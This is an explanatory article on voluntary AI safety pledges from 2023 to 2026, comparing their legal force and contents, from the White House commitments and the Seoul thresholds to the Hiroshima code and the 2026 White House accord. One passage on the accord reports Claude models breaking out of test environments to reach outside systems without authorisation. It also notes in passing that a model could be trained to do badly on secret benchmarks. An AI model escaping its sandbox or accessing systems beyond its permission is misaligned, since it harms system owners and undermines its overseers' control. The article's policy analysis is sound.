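# Voluntary international commitments and declarations on advanced AI safety

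## What are these pledges, and why do governments use them?

Voluntary international commitments on advanced AI safety are promises without legal force that governments and AI companies make about how they will build, test and oversee the most capable AI systems. The series began in May 2023, when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process on generative AI at their summit in Japan. In July the White House obtained promises from seven American companies. Summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and further company promises followed. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 carries the names of presidents, prime ministers and chief executives.

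A pledge is any non-binding promise about AI made by a state or a company. A declaration is a non-binding text that states adopt or endorse together. To endorse a text is to have one's name added to it, without the ratification that many treaties require. A company commitment is a promise that a company makes to a government or at a government's request. Lawyers call these non-binding texts soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but create at most a weak legal duty. Binding law consists of the statutes, regulations and treaties in force that create legal duties.

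The pledges also share a few technical terms. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might try to get its help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, so several pledges address protecting them from theft. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name (Britain's opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute).

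A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That threshold changes, and drafters have had trouble defining it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reports that the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced. The September wording could therefore cover a new model from a less advanced company that the July wording would have excluded.

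### Who promises what to whom

The Bletchley Declaration came out of Britain's AI summit in November 2023. In it, states agreed that AI should be developed and used safely, and promised one another to introduce risk-based policies with transparency and testing and to set up a scientific network, as The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* reported at the time.

Companies made the 2023 White House commitments to the US government. Sixteen firms joined over three rounds, ending with Apple in July 2024, and said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

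Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the first signatories of the Paris Call as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, the heads of ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society organisations. Others may still join.

G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code of October 2023, but it sets out conduct for the organisations developing AI, and each of them decides for itself whether to apply it.

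### What keeps a text from being a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The Bletchley Declaration is a written agreement between states, but it is not a treaty because it is not governed by international law. Whether international law governs an agreement depends on what the parties intended.

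*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains how lawyers decide whether an international agreement is legally binding. If the parties have not stated their intention, lawyers infer it from the agreement's context, negotiating history and form, and from the nature of the commitments. They also presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so a government that wants a non-binding text has to indicate that intention.

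A pledge's title is a poor sign of its legal status. Governments published the November 2026 text under different titles, but the difference has no legal effect. France published it as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Netherlands as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and Canada as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

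Wording is better evidence of whether a text is binding. The treaty on diplomatic relations states an unconditional obligation when it provides that a mission's archives "shall be inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". Declarations tend to use verbs such as "resolve" and "will work towards", which commit the signatories to an attitude or a direction of effort. At the start of the Paris Call, for example, the signatories "reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility". But wording alone does not settle the question. The articles of the International Monetary Fund are a treaty, yet one provision requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The UN General Assembly often states norms in unconditional language although it has no formal legislative power.

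The clearest sign that a text is not legally binding is an explicit statement to that effect. The parties to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as an agreement under international law. The 1992 principles on forests have the words "Non-Legally Binding" in their title.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state establishes internationally that it consents to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. The AI declarations do not call for it. This is only one sign among several that they are not binding, because states can also bind themselves to a treaty by signature alone. Company commitments fall outside the Vienna definition of a treaty because a company is not a state.

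Treaties and declarations therefore differ in the remedies they offer. When a state breaks a treaty, an injured state can demand reparation and may take proportionate measures, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. States can respond to a breach of a declaration by complaining, arguing and applying political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left open how much this difference matters in practice when a treaty has no court or similar body to back it, but they observed that states take great care over how they frame agreements, which suggests that governments believe it matters.

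### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding or not" is a yes-or-no question, and for AI pledges the answer is nearly always no. To tell one pledge from another takes a finer instrument. The one that Abbott and colleagues built measures what they call legalization on three scales:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their behaviour under the rules and procedures of law.
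- Precision is the degree to which the rules define, without ambiguity, the conduct they require, authorise or forbid.
- Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Helsinki Final Act is fairly precise but imposes no legal obligation and delegates little authority. The article places the G7 itself in the lowest class, which is weak on all three, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power.

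AI pledges rank at or near the bottom for obligation, so they differ mainly in precision and delegation. The White House commitments are weak on both. Wang and colleagues found the wording often vague, and had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor the companies. The Hiroshima code does somewhat better. It lists eleven actions, and since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has run a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply them. By May 2026, 25 had done so, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. This is limited, administrative delegation, because publishing answers falls well short of ruling on whether they are good enough.

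The two scales interact. A vague rule can work well if a court applies it, because the court will settle its meaning case by case. Without such a body, the parties the rule is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. For example, a company that has promised red-teaming in general terms decides for itself how much is enough.

A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. The scales also deliberately exclude the content of a rule and whether anyone obeys it, so a declaration can have the same substance as a treaty, and everybody may keep a pledge that scores low.

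Some lawyers reject the idea that law can be binding by degrees. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) surveys the dispute and includes the view of the legal scholar Jan Klabbers, who holds that law cannot be "more or less binding" and that soft law is therefore a confused concept. Constructivists, who study how norms shape what states want, consider a strict division between hard and soft law an illusion, because even domestic statutes differ greatly in their effect on behaviour. The disagreement is about what counts as law, and no position in it makes the Bletchley Declaration enforceable.

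### Why choose a text without legal force?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that softer arrangements often serve the parties better than a treaty would, partly because they are faster to conclude. Negotiators who are not creating legal duties have less reason to fight over each clause, and they don't have to wait for parliaments to ratify the result. The G7 leaders, for example, launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and had a code of conduct by 30 October.

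Uncertainty is perhaps the strongest reason to use soft texts for AI. A government that does not know which rule will look sensible in two years has good reason not to bind itself to one. The White House's first list of frontier models, for instance, included PaLM 2 and Claude 2, which newer systems soon overtook. Parties to a soft text can try a rule, see how it works and change it. Shaffer and Pollack credit the legal scholar Andrew Guzman with a less flattering version of this argument, that states unsure whether they will keep a promise prefer a soft one because breaking it does less harm to their reputation.

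Soft law also requires states to give up less sovereignty. A treaty with a court or an inspectorate gives outsiders a say in decisions that a government would otherwise make alone, and states tend to resist this where they care most about their autonomy. Abbott and colleagues say that soft forms are common in those settings, and where states still disagree about the norms themselves.

Compromise is also easier, because governments with different aims can accept the same loosely worded text. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories to the statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit. The states include China, India, Japan and Ukraine. But ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and that the UK objected that the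 statement did not go far enough on national security.

Companies have their own reasons to make these pledges. Wang and colleagues mention that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting them, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and follow the same practices in countries with different legal systems.

These advantages are equally available to a government that only wants to look active. A declaration takes a summit and some drafting, exposes no company to a fine, and requires no legislation. Klabbers complained in the 1990s that soft law can serve as a smokescreen for administrative power, at the expense of citizens. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a firm's public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the firm changes nothing. The Paris Call drew this kind of criticism within a day. Its company signatories had promised shutdown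 mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out similar gaps in the call that 22 political leaders had endorsed that September: it created no UN agency or mandatory testing regime, and it left the technical thresholds for intervention undefined. Shaffer and Pollack raise the possibility that governments unhappy with an existing binding rule sometimes promote soft texts to undermine it.

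The objection is right that signing demands little of a government, but if a signature meant nothing, the United States and Britain would have had little reason to withhold theirs in February 2025. (Britain's explanation partly supports the critics, since it said the text did not go far enough, which is also their complaint.) A more plausible reading is that governments expect others to hold a text against them later, and they have some grounds for expecting this. Abbott and colleagues point out that non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what people regard as proper conduct and lead to more binding agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and states later turned much of it into a binding covenant, though many other declarations have led to nothing similar.

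### The main pledges, May 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Pledge | Who promises | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Launch of the Hiroshima Process | G7 leaders | One another |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven AI companies | US government |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Eight more companies | US government |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and code | Developers that choose to apply them | G7 governments |
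| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU | One another |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN member states | One another |
| May 2024 | Hiroshima Process Friends Group | States that support the process | One another |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 AI companies | UK and South Korean governments |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten states and the EU | One another |
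| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | UN member states | One another |
| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | US government |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN member states | One another |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | One another |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | States and international organisations | One another |
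| 16 March 2026 | Friends Group Action Plan 2026 | Members of the Hiroshima Process Friends Group | One another |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 political leaders | Mainly requests to companies, governments and UN members |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Six technology companies | US government |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Leaders of six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | One another |

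## What have AI companies promised governments?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises on 21 July 2023, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The later sets of promises include joint commitments made at the Seoul summit, a Chinese industry pledge, testing agreements with safety institutes, and a second White House text, which six companies signed in September 2026. These promises differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result and in who else can see that result.

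### The eight White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments, each with a one-sentence heading and a paragraph or more of detail. Several headings use soft verbs such as "work toward" and "prioritize", and most of what an outsider could check is in the detail below them.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than those on the market in July 2023. The White House gave no measure of overall power, such as a benchmark score or the amount of computing used in training, so each company had to judge whether a new model qualified.

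Red-teaming is the first commitment and the most detailed. The companies promised to build a testing regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major public releases of models in scope. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making weapons easier to design or acquire
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
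- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including its capacity to control physical equipment
- a model's capacity to make copies of itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The red-teaming commitment is fairly precise about which subjects to test but vague about almost everything else. The companies did not agree on how many outside experts to use, how much time to give them, or how much of the model they could examine. They also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly. Because the commitment applies to public releases, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before having to red-team it.

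The second commitment is to work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The heading sets no end point, but the detailed text includes a promise that can be checked. Each company agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The White House gave the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of such a standard. A company could keep this promise by joining a forum, even if it disclosed very little there.

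In the third commitment, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from being released without their approval. They agreed to restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The insider programme must match the protection that a company gives its own most valuable trade secrets, which is a weak standard because a company with poor security everywhere can meet it. Because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier, could sign without changing that practice.

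The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Anyone can check whether a company has such a programme, but the commitment sets no minimum reward and does not require companies to fix the flaws people report.

Under the fifth commitment, companies would develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, using provenance data (a record of origin attached to the file), watermarks (a signal placed in the content itself) or both. They would also provide tools for checking whether an image or recording came from their system. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The commitment leaves out text, which was the main output of most of these companies' products at the time. It also exempts content that is easily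 distinguished from reality and the default voices of AI assistants. The duty to mark content covers only AI systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking system, and the document sets no deadline for developing one.

The sixth commitment, public reporting, is probably the most useful to outsiders. The companies promised to publish a report for each significant public release in scope, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They also agreed to describe their red-teaming procedures in these reports, which gives the public a way to see whether they kept the first commitment. However, a company may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it considers disclosing them irresponsible.

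The last two commitments are too broad to test. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, protecting privacy and protecting children, with no budget, staffing level or date. In the eighth, they agree to support the use of frontier AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and to back education and training. It is hard to see how a company could break this commitment, since selling a model to a hospital would arguably satisfy it.

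The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Its press fact sheet, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy texts as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, added that the Biden administration was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise said that new binding rules would take time and that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

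### Seoul: thresholds and a promise to stop

None of the eight commitments covers what a company does when its tests find a serious danger. Sixteen organisations addressed this on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The host governments published their pledges as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that the text is organised around three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it.

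Each company promises to set a threshold at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It promises to assess its models against that threshold before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and to explain which safeguards will keep the risk below it. It also promises to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

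Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable someone with no training to produce a dangerous pathogen. Its testers find that the model gives that kind of help when its safeguards are switched off. The company adds filters, tightens the security around the model's weights and has the testers try again. If the filters hold, it can release the model. The company has promised to stop if the testers keep getting past the filters and nobody can find a safeguard that works.

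Most companies would find it much easier to test what a model can do than to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the Seoul text allows them to define thresholds in terms of capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards or consultation are meant to begin. A company sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards in a published policy called a safety framework. The signatories promised to publish frameworks focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, whereas the White House commitments had no such deadline.

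The promise to stop is the strongest of the company commitments, but it depends entirely on the company's own judgement. The company chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Home governments may contribute to the choice of threshold "as appropriate", but two companies can still keep the same promise with very different thresholds. Companies may also change their approach later, provided they explain the change publicly. Still, outsiders can hold a company to the specifics of its published framework, and a company that quietly loosened its threshold would break its promise to explain changes. The promise to stop is also much harder to satisfy with a token effort than a promise to red-team a model.

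The first sixteen signatories came from six countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this spread at the time. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, so not every signatory is a private company.

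The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that officials had added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives the total as 20. The new organisations were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax.

The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments as current best practice, almost word for word. Companies such as Zhipu, which had not signed the White House commitments, were making these promises to a foreign government for the first time. Computer Weekly asked Britain's science department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

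### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. The alliance's secretariat is based at a research academy under China's industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier safety.

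Much of this resembles the White House text, but the promise has a different recipient. The Chinese companies made it through an industry body with close ties to the state. Beijing already regulates generative AI services by law, so a Chinese company that signed was adding to its existing legal duties, whereas an American company that signed in July 2023 had no federal statute on frontier models to comply with.

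### Letting governments test models before release

In the promises described so far, the company runs its own tests or picks the experts who do. In an independent evaluation, a body outside the company that built a model tests the model or its safeguards. Some companies have agreed to let governments do this.

Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported, according to Computer Weekly, that three of the four had yet to give Britain's safety institute the access they had agreed to. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US safety institute giving it access to their major new models before and after release. That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

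More companies followed in the spring of 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached new agreements with the American center on pre-deployment evaluation, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British institute on the same day, and the newsletter described it as deliberately broader.

These agreements give a government more than the White House commitments did, because officials can test the model themselves instead of reading about someone else's tests. The government has no veto, so if the institute finds something alarming in the last week before a launch, it can tell the company, but the company decides what to do.

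President Trump added a second American route for voluntary commitments on 2 June 2026, when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order binds federal agencies and gave them 60 days to design a framework that developers could choose whether to join. Trump had come close to signing a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the event after inviting leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

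A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified process that measures the model's cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together so that, for example, critical infrastructure operators can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

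The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Much of the coverage suggested a later end date. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, described a program for sharing models before they reach the public, with access for up to 30 days before release.

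The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at biology would not qualify, whatever risks it posed. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also emphasises cyber defence and lists "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" among the intended beneficiaries. The order rules out using this section to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The government therefore gets early access and time to prepare defences, but no power to delay a release.

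Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates extensive procedures, including classified benchmarks at the NSA and a government-managed review period. The caveat is fair, because a company that hopes to sell to the Defense Department may not feel free to decline. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which is a slight overstatement because the Commerce Department's center had agreed to test models from three more developers while the White House was still drafting the order.

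Officials finished the framework in early August, and the White House arranged a meeting with companies to discuss it but kept the terms secret. According to Axios, as cited in the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the draft, and the administration intended to show the criteria and testing methods only to developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was not marked classified.

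In a letter dated 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups argued that the framework "must be public" and that the government should develop it openly. The White House still had not released it the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a published list of cyber tests could help an attacker, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The case seems weaker for withholding the length of access, the confidentiality rules or the names of participating companies. Outsiders need these details to know what a company has promised by joining.

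### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, less than four months after the June order, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had come to prefer the term "super intelligence" for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, though Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later.

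The text takes up a single page, plus signatures. Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
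- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

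In the promise about hacking, the companies undertake to "ensure" a result, whereas most company commitments cover only a process, such as testing or reporting. Earlier incidents explain the choice of subject. By then, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

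Banks and listed companies have long used this kind of structure, as Mondaq's legal analysis *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It considers the outside audit the most interesting part, because managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. It adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and that developers know things about their systems that regulators don't. An auditor with access to the company could narrow that gap.

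A financial auditor applies public accounting standards, and investors in a listed company can read the auditor's opinion, but the accord names no auditor and has no standards for one to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also specifies no common testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards and best practices at regular meetings among themselves. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and no one has to publish the findings. Mondaq adds that there are no penalties, no government certification and no federal agency to supervise compliance. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the company could comply with the accord by fixing the problem in private, and the public might never hear of it.

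Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and said they would implement the controls whether or not the law required them.

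Work on putting the accord into practice began slowly. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due in 120 days, which means around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this group as made up of senior officials, who will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations among others. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met all six signatories (SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place) and agreed some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out:

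| Date | What the companies agreed to have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (the companies "will aim" for this) |

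These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, at least for anyone who can find out whether an auditor has started work. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for having minimum standards to audit against. An auditor could still do useful work in January, such as telling the company that its draft standards are too weak. Because each company sets its own standards, two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of safety.

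### The 2023 and 2026 White House texts compared

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Mainly generative models stronger overall than any then released | Frontier models, with no definition |
| When companies check | Before or around major public releases | During training and deployment |
| Named dangers | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, tool use, self-copying, bias and discrimination | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
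| Role of outsiders | Experts help with red-teaming; anyone can report flaws for a reward | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Fixing problems | Not covered | Companies promise to do it |
| Public reports | One for each significant release | None |
| Information for governments | Companies work toward sharing it | None |
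| Security of model weights | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Marking AI-generated content | Covered for audio and visual content | Not mentioned |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulation on the same issues | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

Two of the additions are clear improvements. The first is monitoring during training, which addresses harm done before release. In 2023 the companies tied red-teaming to public releases, but a model that breaks into someone else's network during testing has already done harm. The second is that the 2026 signatories promised to fix the problems they find and to make named people inside the company responsible for ensuring this. Still, neither White House text includes a promise like the one made in Seoul to abandon a model that no safeguard can make acceptable.

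The accord drops almost all of the 2023 text's societal commitments, including those on bias, discrimination, privacy, the protection of children and the marking of synthetic images. This fits the wider difference between the two administrations, and a one-page document has to leave things out. The loss of public reporting is more serious for safety, because it affects how outsiders learn about everything else. In 2023, a researcher could expect a public report with the results of adversarial testing for each major model. Under the accord, the equivalent findings go to a committee of directors.

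Five of the six companies in the accord had also made the 2023 commitments, including Nvidia, which joined in the September round. Three of the original seven signatories, Amazon, Inflection AI and Microsoft, are not part of the accord, and neither are most of the companies that joined the commitments later.

The accord does not cancel the earlier promises. Until regulation replaces them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI should still publish safety reports, in addition to anything their auditors report to the board. The 2023 White House commitments do not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state or European law has already released it from some of them. xAI never made the 2023 commitments, but it promised in Seoul to report publicly on its models.

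## What does the G7 Hiroshima Process ask of developers?

The Hiroshima code has no list of signatories and no procedure for joining, unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, in which named companies made promises to governments. The code covers some subjects the company commitments leave out, such as copyright and the quality of training data, but it gives developers wide discretion on almost all of them. Its most unusual feature, the OECD questionnaire, came later.

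### From summit to code in five months

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. The ministers met online on 7 September. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*, they used an OECD report to agree on the main risks, including disinformation, breaches of privacy and threats to intellectual property. They described an international code of conduct for developers as one of the most urgent tasks, and settled the outline of the principles it would be based on.

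The G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The ministers had also planned guidance for all "AI actors", a term that covers organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. On 1 December they endorsed a package called the Comprehensive Policy Framework. Its major components are the code and the principles for all AI actors, according to the *Documents of Achievement* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

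The code took five months, which is quick for an international text, probably because little of it was new. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code builds on policies G7 members already had and matches them closely. The developer Inflection AI, which had made the White House commitments that July, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for extending commitments of that kind beyond the United States.

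### How the principles differ from the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have the same eleven headings and much the same preamble. They differ mostly in the detail under each heading.

The first heading, for instance, covers finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life. Under the principles, developers should use both internal tests and independent external ones, such as red-teaming. The code repeats this, lists seven kinds of risk to look for, and adds that developers should test in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. Both documents call for a public report on every significant new release, but only the code describes what the report should contain.

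The code is more detailed than the principles but not always stricter. The eleventh principle states that "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported". The code lists transparency only as one of several measures that a developer's handling of data "could include". A developer that disclosed nothing about its training data would fall short of the principle but could still claim to follow the code. The tenth principle also includes contributing to technical standards, which the code only encourages. The code goes further on copyright-protected content, which the principles do not mention.

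### What the eleven actions require

The code applies to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. The G7 set no measure of "most advanced", so each developer has to judge whether its systems qualify. If they do, it should apply the eleven actions in proportion to the risks.

The wording varies in strength. In some places organisations "commit" to do something, in others they "should" do it, and in many they "are encouraged" to. The stronger verbs often come with qualifiers that leave developers some discretion. For example, the sentence in which developers commit to pay attention to the seven kinds of risk ends with "as appropriate".

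The code comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble, which says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define a substantial risk or name anyone to decide whether a system poses one. The code also does not require developers to set their own thresholds, as the Seoul signatories later promised to do.

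#### Risks before and after release

The first action, which is the most detailed, lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they design their tests. These include the five areas in the White House text of July 2023: weapons, cyber capabilities, links to tools and physical systems, self-copying, and harms such as discrimination. The G7 extended these to nuclear weapons and to models that train other models. It also added threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation, and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

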